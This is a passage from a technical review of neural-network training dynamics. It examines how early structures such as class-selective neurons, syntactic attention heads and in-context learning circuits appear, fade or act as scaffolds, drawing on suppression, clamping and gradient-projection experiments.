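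Clamping has a similar weakness, because the result can depend on where the ready-made part comes from. In their induction-head study, Singh and colleagues copied the first layer from a finished network, the donor, held it fixed, and trained the second layer. Learning was much faster when the donor had started from the same initial weights as the network in training. All the donors could do the same computation, but they wrote the results into different directions of the token representation, and the second layer had to learn where to read them. If changing the donor changes the outcome, the difference may therefore come from where the donor writes its results rather than from what it computes. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying activations, such as a perfect attention pattern, instead of weights.

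Clamping a head can also stop it from doing something useful. Fixing one or several first-layer heads on the previous token made little difference to learning, but fixing all of them slowed it severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally help with copying.

Finally, a run may be too short, so that a delay looks like a failure. In the invented example, stopping at step 20,000 would have suggested that the later mechanism couldn't form without the early structure. In a real case reported by Aquino-Michaels, only 3 of 16 plain networks succeeded when the learning rate fell to its minimum over 2,000 steps. When the decline was spread over 4,000 steps, which kept the rate higher for longer, 11 had succeeded by step 2,000 and 13 by step 4,000. At a constant rate, 14 succeeded within 12,000 steps, which take about as long to compute as 2,000 steps with the aid. So most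 plain networks could learn the task, and the aid mainly helped them learn it sooner.

The clearest sign that a run was too short is that accuracy was still rising when training stopped. In one set of plain networks, five of the eight that hadn't succeeded by step 2,000 had already reached between 57% and 70% accuracy. But a flat curve doesn't prove that a network won't improve, because these networks stay at chance until just before they succeed. Nor does it prove that nothing has formed, because a network can store much of the information without learning to read it. In failed plain networks with accuracies of about 3–14%, a simple decoder recovered 52% of the stored values from C, but only 5% when given the wrong key.

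Aquino-Michaels therefore recommends comparing how soon runs succeed instead of counting successes at one cut-off. The measure is the hazard, the chance that a run still on the plateau will leave it in the next interval. Over 144 runs at three learning rates and three levels of difficulty, the aid multiplied the hazard by 6.4 (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 11.7).

The cut-off matters because the same aid can look essential in a short experiment and almost useless in a long one. In an invented example, a plain run has a 2% chance of success in each interval, so 33% of plain runs will have succeeded after 20 intervals and 98% after 200. An aid that multiplies the chance per interval by 6.4 raises the first figure to 94% but can barely improve the second.

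Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 16 seeds per condition at the original budget, Aquino-Michaels could not distinguish the aid from a constant learning rate, and the hazard ratio between them could have been anywhere from 0.6 to 4.3.

### Spiking neurons that matter mainly during learning

Keskin (2026), in *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, ran several of these arms on a network of spiking neurons, which communicate through brief pulses. The network has 2,000 interconnected neurons and another 40 that connect input directly to output. Keskin modelled the 40 loosely on Von Economo neurons, large cells found in brain regions that matter for social behaviour. The task was only to tell busy artificial spike patterns from quiet ones, and Keskin does not claim to model social cognition.

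With the 40 extra neurons, 49 of 50 networks reached 80% accuracy within 50 epochs, compared with 35 of 50 matched networks without them. The networks that reached 80% ended at almost the same accuracy, 99.0% with the extra neurons and 98.6% without. The two groups differed in how reliably they learned, and averaging final accuracy over all the networks would have confused this with how well the successful ones performed.

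Keskin reports that the scaffold hypothesis predicted, before any experiment, that trained networks would largely manage without the 40 neurons. Switching these neurons off after training left 16 of 20 networks unchanged. Three others lost about two percentage points or less, and one fell from 98.9% to 62.0%. A prediction made in advance is stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards, but only Keskin's account establishes that the prediction came first. The results are also consistent with the neurons being a by-product of training, so the case for a scaffold depends on the higher rate of success when the neurons were present during training.

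Keskin also removed the neurons at different points in training. None of 13 networks failed when the neurons were missing from the start, and none of 12 failed when the neurons stayed until the end. Removal at epoch 5 caused 2 failures in 13, and removal at epoch 10 or epoch 25 caused 1 in 12 each. One network reached 99.5% without the neurons but only 53.0% when it lost them at epoch 5. Keskin concludes that the rest of the network comes to depend on the neurons for a time. If so, suppression in mid-training can do more harm than suppression from the start, and a researcher who tested only one late starting point could mistake a temporary dependence for a permanent one. But four failures in three networks are too few to establish this pattern.

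Failures without the neurons were also oddly uneven across seeds. The main experiment had 15 failures in 50 seeds, but only 2 were in the first 25, so the other 13 must have been in the last 25. None of the 13 seeds used for the timing test failed, which would have a probability of about 1% if the true failure rate were 30%, as in the main experiment.

Keskin argues that the neurons do more than speed up learning, because the two failed networks whose progress was recorded stayed at chance for all 50 epochs. Aquino-Michaels's results weaken this argument. The recurrent networks also stayed at chance before abruptly succeeding, and the kind of falling learning rate Keskin used had kept many of them from succeeding. Longer runs at a constant learning rate would show whether the failures of Keskin's networks were permanent.

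The reason for the benefit is also uncertain. Keskin proposed that the direct path carries learning signals that would otherwise fade on their way through the interconnected neurons. If so, the signals should be weaker in networks without the path, but they were about 1.5 times as strong as in networks with it. Keskin also did not test networks with the same number of plain input-to-output connections, and names this as the most important missing control. Without it, we can't tell whether any shortcut would have helped as much as the neuron-like one.

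### Blocking directions of learning

Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, used gradient projection, which prevents the weights from moving in chosen directions. This is stricter than a penalty, which only discourages a structure.

Honarvar first trained one-layer transformers with 13,472 parameters on an induction task without intervening, and recorded the weights every 10 steps for 10,000 steps. The resulting 1,000 updates were then broken down into modes, which are directions in which many weights move together in fixed proportions. Honarvar ranked the modes by how much movement along them had changed the network's output.

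A second run starts from the same initial weights, but with the leading modes blocked. At each step, the gradient ∇, which normally determines how the weights change, is replaced by

∇ − U Uᵀ ∇

The columns of U are the blocked modes, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Uᵀ∇ measures how far the gradient points along each mode, and multiplying by U converts those amounts back into a vector over the weights, which the formula subtracts from the gradient. With two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) and a blocked mode of (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the first weight doesn't change. This works because each step in plain gradient descent, which Honarvar used, is proportional to the gradient. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, which could bring back movement along a blocked mode.

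Honarvar compared this with two controls. One blocked modes in which the weights had moved a similar amount but with less effect on the output. The other shuffled the leading modes' values within each tensor (a block of weights such as one matrix) and flipped some of their signs. The table shows mean accuracy over five seeds on sequences held out from training, with one, three and five modes blocked.

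| Blocked directions | Accuracy at step 7,000 | Accuracy at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Leading modes | 29.8%, 21.5%, 38.6% | 34.6%, 35.6%, 48.3% |
| Modes with similar movement | 89.1%, 86.1%, 87.0% | 93.2%, 93.7%, 98.0% |
| Shuffled modes | 95.7%, 96.0%, 95.8% | 99.5%, 99.5%, 99.5% |

The modes with similar movement are the better control for the strength of the penalty. Blocking them did some harm, but far less than blocking the leading modes, so general interference with training can't explain most of the effect. The shuffled modes are a weaker control because, among more than 13,000 possible directions, a few random ones probably contain very little of the gradient, and blocking them does the network almost no harm.

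The experiment shows that certain directions mattered for learning the task within the time allowed. It doesn't identify an early structure that supported a later one, because the modes are computed from an entire finished run and may include the changes that built the final mechanism. To test for a scaffold, a researcher could compute the modes only from updates made before the early structure peaked, then check that blocking them prevented that structure from forming.

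The length of the runs also limits the conclusion. Every unblocked run had passed 90% by step 7,000, and no run with its leading modes blocked had done so by step 10,000, when training stopped. The delay was therefore more than 3,000 steps, with no known upper limit. Mean accuracy with the leading modes blocked still rose by 5 to 14 percentage points over those last 3,000 steps. Honarvar notes that the runs cannot show whether the blocked networks would eventually have recovered. They might have reached 99% by another route, which would make the effect a pure delay, or they might have levelled off far below it.

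## Timed suppression in an image classifier and a language model

Two studies have tried timed suppression on structures that networks form on their own. Ranadive and colleagues suppressed neurons in an image classifier that respond mainly to one class of picture, and Chen and colleagues suppressed a language model's attention between grammatically linked words. Neither group tested an equally strong penalty on an unrelated structure, so it is harder to tell whether their results came from suppressing these particular structures or from the penalty itself.

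### Class-selective neurons

Neurons near the output of an image classifier have to distinguish classes because the network has to predict a class. Class-selective neurons also appear in early and intermediate layers, but a trained network seems to depend on them very little. Ranadive and colleagues found that in fully trained networks, ablating the most selective neurons in these layers did less harm than ablating neurons at random.

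Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks have to learn such neurons at all. They scored each neuron with a selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, μ_rest is its average for all other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.9 for goldfish and 0.3 for everything else has an index of 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and close to 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. A neuron with some information about many classes would score low, so the index doesn't measure usefulness in general.

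They then added the average index to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (mean SI)

A negative α suppresses selectivity and a positive α promotes it. With a constant negative α, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity about 2.5-fold in ResNet20, a small network, without losing accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small images. A 20-fold reduction lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In ResNet18, suppression raised accuracy by more than 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of a standard photograph collection. Promoting selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

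These results make class-selective neurons look like by-products or mild competitors. They also count against the neurons being a scaffold in those small networks, because a penalty applied throughout training also acts at the start, when a scaffold would form. Ranadive and colleagues used a larger network and stronger penalties, and examined when in training selectivity mattered.

### A burst in the first epoch

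Ranadive and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. An image passes through four successive modules of this network. The researchers counted each channel (the output of one filter across the whole image) as a neuron.

Average selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. Extra checkpoints within each epoch showed that the rise happened in roughly the first 2,000 batches, a fifth of the epoch. In the first three modules, selectivity then fell over the next few epochs, settling at about 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two and 0.4 in the third. In the last module, it stayed at about 0.7.

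Ranadive and colleagues tested whether the neurons' function also faded by ablating neurons at successive epochs, starting with the most selective. In the first and third modules, this did more damage early in training than later, relative to the network's accuracy at the time, while random ablation did about the same damage throughout. The trend was less clear in the second module. Random ablation was more harmful even in the early epochs, so selective neurons were never especially important to the network's current answers.

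The burst may occur because the network is still simple at that stage. A newly initialized network is close to linear, and in the first few epochs the representations in the first module closely resembled those in the last. ResNet-50 also has skip connections, which let signals bypass layers. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that all layers learn crude class detectors together, and that later layers use the earlier layers' detectors as shortcuts for classifying images. They did not test this by blocking the shortcuts.

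### When suppression does harm

In the suppression experiments, Ranadive and colleagues penalized selectivity only in the first three modules, because the last module needs it to classify images. The main comparison used α = −20 and five networks per condition.

| When the penalty acted | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onward, α = −1 | Little difference from no penalty |
| From epoch 0 onward, α = −5 | Lower than when the penalty started at epoch 5 |
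| From epoch 0 onward, α = −10 or −20 | Much lower than when the penalty started at epoch 5 |
| From any of epochs 1 to 5 onward | About the same as with no penalty |
| First four epochs only, α = −20 | Lower at first, with recovery by about epoch 20 |

At α = −20, the networks penalized from epoch 0 still had not recovered by epoch 60. Starting the penalty one epoch later prevented nearly all the damage, so the early learning that later training depended on was complete by the end of the first epoch.

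Suppression caused lasting damage only when the penalty started early and stayed on. Suppression that was only early caused a delay, and suppression that was only late did almost nothing. One would expect this pattern if the early burst were a scaffold.

Ranadive and colleagues describe the first epoch as a critical period, a term that usually implies later training can't undo the damage. They cite work by Achille and colleagues in which corrupted data early in training permanently impaired a network's performance. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) lists such a period among several very early changes, along with the emergence of small subnetworks that can be trained in isolation. Because ResNet-50 recovered after release, the first epoch was not critical in this strict sense, at least for final accuracy, except in networks that remained under the penalty.

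### How far the classifier supports a scaffold

The strong penalty might have disrupted a network that had not yet learned anything. At α = −20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss. A network that assigns equal probability to 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9, so the penalty could be almost as large as the classification loss. The networks might have found a way to keep selectivity low that made classification hard to learn, and been stuck with it until the penalty ended. This would also explain why starting the penalty after one epoch did no harm, since the network had begun to classify images by then.

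An equally disruptive penalty on some unrelated property, applied from epoch 0, would distinguish these explanations. Ranadive and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding ordinary regularization after the early phase made little difference, so such a penalty might also be harmless if it started at epoch 1.

The results at different penalty strengths fit either account. If a penalty of −1 left most of the early burst intact, the burst could still have served as a scaffold. If that penalty removed most of the burst, the harm at −20 would more likely come from the penalty itself. Plotting final accuracy against the height of the first-epoch peak, instead of against α, would help distinguish the two accounts. Leavitt and Morcos's 20-fold reduction in ResNet20 suggests that very low selectivity need not be disastrous in a small network on an easier task.

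In the smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34 networks that Ranadive and colleagues trained, only the last two modules had an early burst. Even so, a penalty of −20 starting at epoch 0 did more harm than one starting at epoch 5. The third module's burst could explain this, or the penalty might do harm even where there is no burst to suppress. Penalizing only the first two modules of ResNet18, which had no early burst, would be a simple test.

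Promoting selectivity also failed to help. Ranadive and colleagues applied penalty strengths of +10 and +20 to the first three modules for the first four epochs, which drove the selectivity index close to 1 and severely lowered accuracy. Accuracy also fell when they applied strengths of +1 and +5 to all four modules, for either four epochs or one. The penalty made neurons more selective without ensuring that they detected the right classes or combined usefully, so it didn't supply the kind of ready-made scaffold that should speed up learning. The results rule out the idea that more early selectivity is always better, but they are compatible with selectivity serving as a scaffold only at moderate levels.

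Suppressing and promoting selectivity also both made the networks predict some classes too often in the first few epochs. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network without selective neurons has difficulty starting to learn and so overfits to a few classes. But promoting selectivity caused the same imbalance, so the cause looks more like a general disturbance than the loss of selective neurons.

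The timing makes it a reasonable hypothesis that class-selective neurons act as a scaffold in ResNet-50, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's statement that early selectivity is "critical to the successful training of the network". The paper measures overall accuracy, not the formation of any particular later mechanism, so it remains unclear what the neurons would be a scaffold for. The paper also acknowledges that how early selectivity helps is unknown.

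There seems to be no published replication of the timed suppression. The closest recent work, *IRIS* (2026), tracked a different property, selectivity for edge orientation, through the public checkpoints of a large vision transformer. Early layers acquired it very early in training and kept it, while later layers gradually lost it. So selectivity can also decline in a modern architecture, though in different layers and much more slowly than in ResNet-50. *IRIS* compared checkpoints without intervening, so it doesn't show whether the lost selectivity had helped.

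### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues trained BERT to fill in masked words in text from Wikipedia and books. During training, some attention heads begin to specialize in grammatical relations. For example, one head might link adjectives to their nouns and another verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

To measure it, they use attention to predict grammatical structure. For each word, a head's predicted grammatical parent (the word it modifies or depends on) is whichever word has the strongest attention link with it in either direction. They choose the best head for each type of relation. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the proportion of these heads' predictions that match a standard grammatical analysis.

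Their penalty acts on the attention itself. For two grammatically linked words x and y,

γ(x, y) = strongest attention from x to y + strongest attention from y to x

loss = masked-word loss + λ Σ γ(x, y)

The sum covers all the linked pairs in a text. The strongest attention can come from any head in any layer, so moving the pattern to a different head doesn't avoid the penalty. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.001 for temporary suppression and a negative λ for promotion.

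They also needed a definition of when an ability takes off. For a measure f, they chose the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This finds the sharpest upward bend in the curve. If UAS rises by 1 point in the 5,000 steps before t and by 20 points in the 5,000 steps after it, the value at t is 19.

In all three runs, the bend in UAS came first, as the masked-word loss began to fall steeply. Chen and colleagues call this bend the structure onset. UAS soon levelled off while the loss kept falling. The capabilities onset, a similar bend in the BLiMP score, came only after that. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", and the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair.

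Syntactic attention did not fade after the structure onset. UAS stayed high, though less steadily in some runs than in others. In BERT, therefore, help and competition occur in the same lasting structure.

When Chen and colleagues changed the time of the structure onset, the capabilities onset still came after it, which is evidence that the order is not a coincidence. When they promoted the structure, the capabilities onset came before UAS had levelled off, which suggests that the structure only needs to reach some minimum strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar approach to induction heads, in which researchers built the previous-token head's contribution into the attention computation so that the circuit could form within a single layer.

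### Permanent and brief suppression

The table compares four versions of BERT, with results averaged over three runs of each. A lower loss is better. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. Chen and colleagues trained each model further on these tasks before testing it.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss at 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
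| No intervention | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, so 100,000 steps corresponds to about 13 billion tokens, not the roughly 13 million that Chen and colleagues report.

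Permanent suppression mainly harmed grammar. By 300,000 steps the suppressed model had nearly caught up on GLUE, but it scored 0.62 on BLiMP, where guessing would give 0.50. This is probably because many grammatical choices depend on a linked word. To choose between "themselves" and "himself", the model has to find "patients", and the penalty discourages the most direct way of doing so. Chen and colleagues say that the model still finds other ways to represent some grammatical abilities eventually.

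The suppressed models were still under the penalty when training ended, so it is unclear whether they failed because grammar could not develop without syntactic attention or because the finished grammatical mechanism uses syntactic attention every time it runs. Suppressing it only after the capabilities onset would help to distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

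The penalty may also have suppressed more than syntactic attention. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so penalizing attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Nearby words did receive less attention in the suppressed model than in ordinary BERT. Chen and colleagues accept that the important structure might be something closely related to syntactic attention rather than the exact pattern they measured. A penalty on unlinked words at the same distances would have been a useful control.

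Promoting the structure improved the loss early in training but made it much worse later, and did not clearly improve grammar. In contrast, biasing every head's attention towards the correct pattern helped transformers learn toy tasks in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). On one task, an ordinary transformer had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, while the assisted transformer converged in under 1,000. The supplied pattern was exactly what that task required. In ordinary text, a word's grammatical neighbours are only part of the useful context, and forcing more attention onto them may leave too little for the rest.

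### Why 3,000 steps can help and longer suppression can block

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention from the start of training, the loss began to fall steeply at around step 6,000, well before it does in ordinary BERT. They interpret this as the onset of an alternative strategy that syntactic attention normally holds back.

The alternative strategy seems to use words from a wider stretch of text, with less regard for grammar or distance. Chen and colleagues tested this by masking a word in short passages of different lengths. The suppressed model improved first on the longest passages and then on progressively shorter ones. In ordinary BERT, the improvements appeared to happen simultaneously at the structure onset, though widely spaced checkpoints could have hidden a sequence. The suppressed model's attention also depended less on distance, but attention weights describe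 the strategy only roughly because they do not directly show which words a prediction depends on.

On this account, brief suppression helps because it lets the model learn from wider context before its attention settles on grammatical neighbours. Chen and colleagues suggest that the associations it learns also provide a better basis for syntactic attention. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the structure onset came earlier and UAS rose more than usual.

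However, the alternative strategy was not yet visible at step 3,000 and appeared only at about step 6,000. If the explanation is right, the benefit must come from preparatory learning that had not yet sharply reduced the loss. The penalty may instead have put the weights in a better position for some unrelated reason. Briefly suppressing attention between random pairs of words would have tested this too.

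Longer suppression had the opposite effect. As Chen and colleagues lifted the suppression later, UAS rose later and by less, and eventually it did not clearly rise at all. They conclude that the network can't go through the structure onset after the alternative transition. The alternative strategy may already have reduced the loss enough to leave little pressure for syntactic attention to form, or it may have committed the heads to other patterns. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The block seems permanent, but the runs show only that it lasted for the period they covered.

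Loss, GLUE and BLiMP results were all worse when suppression ended during the alternative transition than when it ended well before or well after. Models whose suppression ended later had less time to recover before step 100,000, so Chen and colleagues also compared models exactly 50,000 steps after suppression ended and found the same overall pattern. A researcher who tried ending suppression at only one time could therefore have concluded that early suppression was helpful, harmful or nearly neutral.

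Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this is a critical learning period. They first suggest that the alternative transition ends one, because syntactic attention can't form afterwards. Elsewhere they say that the early phases would not count as critical, because the model learns the suppressed behaviour as soon as it can. Both statements can be true if the duration of suppression matters, since syntactic attention can still form after brief suppression but seemingly not after prolonged suppression.

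### How much the brief suppression gained

The advantage of brief suppression was small and temporary. At 100,000 steps the masked-word loss was 1.75 with brief suppression and 1.77 without intervention. Chen and colleagues report that this difference was statistically significant but that the gains on GLUE and BLiMP were not. Both losses have a standard error of 0.01, so the difference between the rounded figures is only about 1.4 times its own standard error.

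Chen and colleagues also did only three runs per model, and they chose 3,000 steps because it gave the best loss at this same checkpoint. Testing the best of several durations on the measure used to pick it tends to exaggerate the benefit. New runs with the duration fixed in advance would give a fairer estimate.

By 300,000 steps the two models had the same loss, and no difference in quality was significant, so brief suppression at most sped up training. However, the predictions of briefly suppressed models differed more from those of ordinary models than ordinary models' predictions differed from one another. Competition early in training may therefore have affected which solution the network found without making that solution better.

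### Later evidence on syntactic attention

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, partly replicated the sudden appearance of syntactic attention. They trained smaller BERT models on datasets of different sizes, with repeated passes over each dataset, and measured UAS at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Syntactic attention was weak in models trained on small datasets and rose sharply over a particular range of dataset sizes. They also analysed a simplified attention model mathematically and found that its heads begin to specialize at a critical ratio of training examples to input dimensions.

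In ordinary training, a model trains on more data as it takes more steps, so a sudden onset might partly reflect the amount of data. Catteau and colleagues' results make this plausible for syntactic attention. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since three thousand steps of suppression shifted the onset in Chen and colleagues' models without giving them any additional text. Catteau and colleagues did not suppress syntactic attention, so they did not test whether grammar depends on it.

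In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) present a more direct challenge. They studied four heads in GPT-2 small that tend to attend from a verb to its subject. In a sentence such as "The flower by the bed is", the next word might be "blooming", which fits the flower, or "made", which fits the bed. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to "bed".

If the model relied on these heads to identify the subject, redirecting them should have made it switch to words that fit the bed. Timkey and Linzen scored its preference on a scale where 1 matches a sentence containing only the true subject and 0 matches a sentence containing only the other noun. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject. For comparison, they redirected random sets of four other heads, resampling the heads and sentences many times. The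 random heads had the larger effect on this score in 12.3% of the resamplings, too many to show that the syntactic heads mattered more than others. On a second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, which slightly favours the syntactic heads.

Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also travel by other routes, or that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training and now be a vestige. If they are a vestige, a steady UAS would not show that syntactic attention was still useful. Timkey and Linzen could not test this possibility because GPT-2 has no public intermediate checkpoints, so they suggest using Pythia. Yao and colleagues found that different heads come to carry agreement in Pythia, which makes the idea more plausible. However, they studied which heads matter for "is" and "are", not whether the earlier heads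 kept attending to subjects.

Timkey and Linzen's result conflicts less with Chen and colleagues' than it first appears to. Chen and colleagues suppressed attention across all grammatical relations while BERT was learning, whereas Timkey and Linzen redirected four heads in a trained model of a different kind, using 48 sentences with one structure. This narrower intervention could easily have little effect on a trained model, even one that had needed syntactic attention to learn grammar. Starting Chen and colleagues' penalty after the capabilities onset would be a more direct test, showing whether BERT still needs syntactic attention once it has learned grammar.

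## In-context learning that appears and then fades

In-context learning (ICL) in small transformers is a more complete example than class-selective neurons, which faded without a known later mechanism, or syntactic attention, which did not fade. Researchers have observed both ICL's decline and the strategy that replaces it.

### The discovery

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence had eight drawings, each followed by a label, then a ninth drawing, the query, whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight drawings showed the same character as the query and had its label. Three others showed a second character, so the network couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label.

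Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from a matching example (ICL) or memorize it (in-weights learning, or IWL). To test for ICL, Singh and colleagues relabelled two characters as 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so memorized labels were useless and guessing would score 50%. To test for IWL, they left the query's character out of the examples.

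Their main network had 12 layers and trained on 1,600 characters. Its ICL accuracy rose and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the IWL test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the decline in ICL. In earlier work, Chan and colleagues had used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before ICL had peaked, and saw no decline. They had seen ICL fade only when some training sequences lacked the query's character, which forced the network to memorize. The 2023 result was more surprising because copying from the examples was always enough to solve the training task.

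The network had ample opportunity to memorize the drawings. A run of 50 million steps with 32 sequences per step covers 1.6 billion sequences (not the 640 million that the paper gives). Sequences almost never repeated, because more than 10²⁷ were possible. But there were only 32,000 drawings, so each one served as the query about 50,000 times.

A side experiment suggested that the later strategy wasn't purely IWL. Singh and colleagues put the query's correct label back into the context but paired it with a drawing of a different character. This pairing gave no information about which label belonged to the query, yet accuracy was higher than when the label was absent.

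### One sequence and four tests

In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced the decline in a network small enough to analyze in detail, with two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward blocks. They trained it on 12,800 characters, counting rotated and flipped versions as new ones. Each sequence has two labelled drawings followed by a query showing the same character as one of them.

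"Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning in Transformers" reports that in-context learning (ICL) gives way to a hybrid strategy called context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). In CIWL, the network uses memorized associations to pick the right label, but only from the labels present in the context. The paper uses four sets of test sequences, called evaluators, to distinguish the strategies.

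Suppose that during training character X always has the label 24, Y has 25 and V has 31. The table shows how each strategy would respond when the query is X.

| Sequence | Labelled drawings | ICL | CIWL | IWL | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ICL evaluator | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | Guess | Guess | 0 |
| IWL evaluator | V 31, Y 25 | Guess | Guess | 24 | 24 |
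| CIWL evaluator | V 24, Y 25 | Guess | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Flip evaluator | X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 25 |

All three strategies give the same answer on the training sequence, so training accuracy doesn't show which one the network is using. In the Flip evaluator, the labels in the examples conflict with the memorized labels. The label from the examples counts as correct, so a score of 1 means that ICL determines the answer, and a score of 0 means that memorized labels do.

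A network using pure IWL would pass both the CIWL and IWL evaluators, but these networks almost never passed the IWL evaluator. Even in a run 16 times as long as the main one, accuracy on the IWL evaluator reached only 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all 12,800 labels.

The scoring complicates this comparison. On every evaluator except the IWL one, Singh and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the two labels in the context, so guessing scores 50%. Weak memories might be enough to choose between two labels but not among 12,800. The network did have such memories, since it still chose the right label on the CIWL evaluator 62.5% of the time with all its attention heads disabled, using only a direct path from input to output. But when they disabled only that path, accuracy fell just from 98.7% to 96.7%. The heads, which can read the context, therefore account for most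 of the success.

### From 3 million to 20 million sequences

Accuracy was flat until the second-layer heads of the induction circuit formed. ICL then quickly became dominant, and the Flip score peaked. Both ICL and CIWL were present from about 3 million to 20 million sequences, or roughly 94,000 to 625,000 training steps. The Flip score fell during this period, passing 50% when the two strategies were about equally strong. It ended at 0, with the CIWL score close to 1. Changing the random initial weights changed the timing of the curves but not their general shape.

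The ICL evaluator uses the labels 0 and 1, which have no memorized link to the characters, so it tests whether the network can still use the examples when memory is no help. The Flip evaluator tests whether the network follows the examples or its memory when the two conflict. The network can therefore stop favoring the examples before it loses the ability to use them. In a short run from the 2023 study with 12,800 characters, scores on a flipped-label test rose and then fell while accuracy on the ordinary ICL test showed no visible decline.

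### How CIWL finds the label

In the CIWL sequence above, the label 24 follows a drawing of V, and the network has to give 24 as the label for X. It seems to do this in three steps:

1. At each label, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself and add information derived from it. Singh and colleagues believe that this information resembles a typical drawing of the label's usual character, so the position holding 24 would contain something like a typical X.
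2. At the query, the second-layer heads look for a position whose information matches the drawing of X. They attend mainly to 24, even though a V comes before it.
3. The same heads copy 24 to the output.

The evidence for the second and third steps is fairly direct. By the end of training, second-layer heads on average gave about 80% of their attention to the right label, whichever character it followed. To test copying, Singh and colleagues switched off all but one second-layer head and fixed how much attention it gave to each of the two labels. The more attention the head gave to the right label, the more often the network answered with that label. The researchers could not directly verify the first step, the conversion of a label into something like a typical drawing.

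They then removed different contributions of the first layer from the trained network. An attention head compares a query vector, computed at the query position, with a key at each earlier position, and the match determines where the head attends. It then copies a value from the positions it attends to. The first layer can influence the queries, keys and values, and it can also contribute directly to the output.

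| First-layer contribution removed | Accuracy on the CIWL evaluator |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Direct contribution to the output | 98.5% |
| Contribution to the second layer's query vectors | 95.4% |
| Contribution to its values | 59.3% |
| Contribution to its keys | 57.5% |

Removing the first layer's contribution to either the keys or the values eliminates more than 80% of the network's advantage over guessing, which scores 50%. The second layer therefore depends on the first both to find the right label and to copy it properly. It depends on the first layer much less to represent the query drawing.

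This dependence is odd, because CIWL doesn't require two layers. When Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on the same data, it learned CIWL just as well, with its heads attending directly to the right label, but it never developed ICL. The two-layer network's reliance on its first layer therefore comes from the particular solution it found. Induction circuits also feed first-layer information into the second layer's keys and values, so Singh and colleagues suspected that ICL and CIWL were using the same parts.

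The network has only eight second-layer heads, with eight dimensions each, to store the associations between 12,800 characters and their labels. The heads' attention looks similar on average but can differ considerably on individual sequences. Sharpening one head's attention improved its accuracy when it worked alone, but often lowered accuracy when all the heads were active. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads store overlapping associations in combination, though they call the evidence preliminary.

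### The switch in Layer 1

The Flip sequence (X 25, Y 24, then X) shows how little the network needs to change to switch between the two strategies. Under ICL, previous-token heads in the first layer put information about the X drawing at the position holding 25, so the second layer finds its match there and outputs 25. Under CIWL, the first-layer heads attend from each label to itself, so the position holding 24 contains information about a typical X, and the same second-layer search finds its match there and outputs 24.

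At the label positions, the first layer attended mostly to the preceding drawing or to the label itself. As this account predicts, its attention shifted from the drawing to the label as ICL declined. In the main run, three of the eight first-layer heads produced the previous-token attention. Disabling them at checkpoints where ICL was strong reduced accuracy on the ICL evaluator to chance.

Attention in the second layer seemed to change just as much. On Flip sequences, its heads first attended to the label that followed the matching drawing and later to the other label. But a head's attention depends on its input as well as its own weights, so the pattern can't show which changed. Anyone who identified induction heads by attention pattern alone, as Xu did in language models, could conclude that these heads had stopped being induction heads even if only their input had changed.

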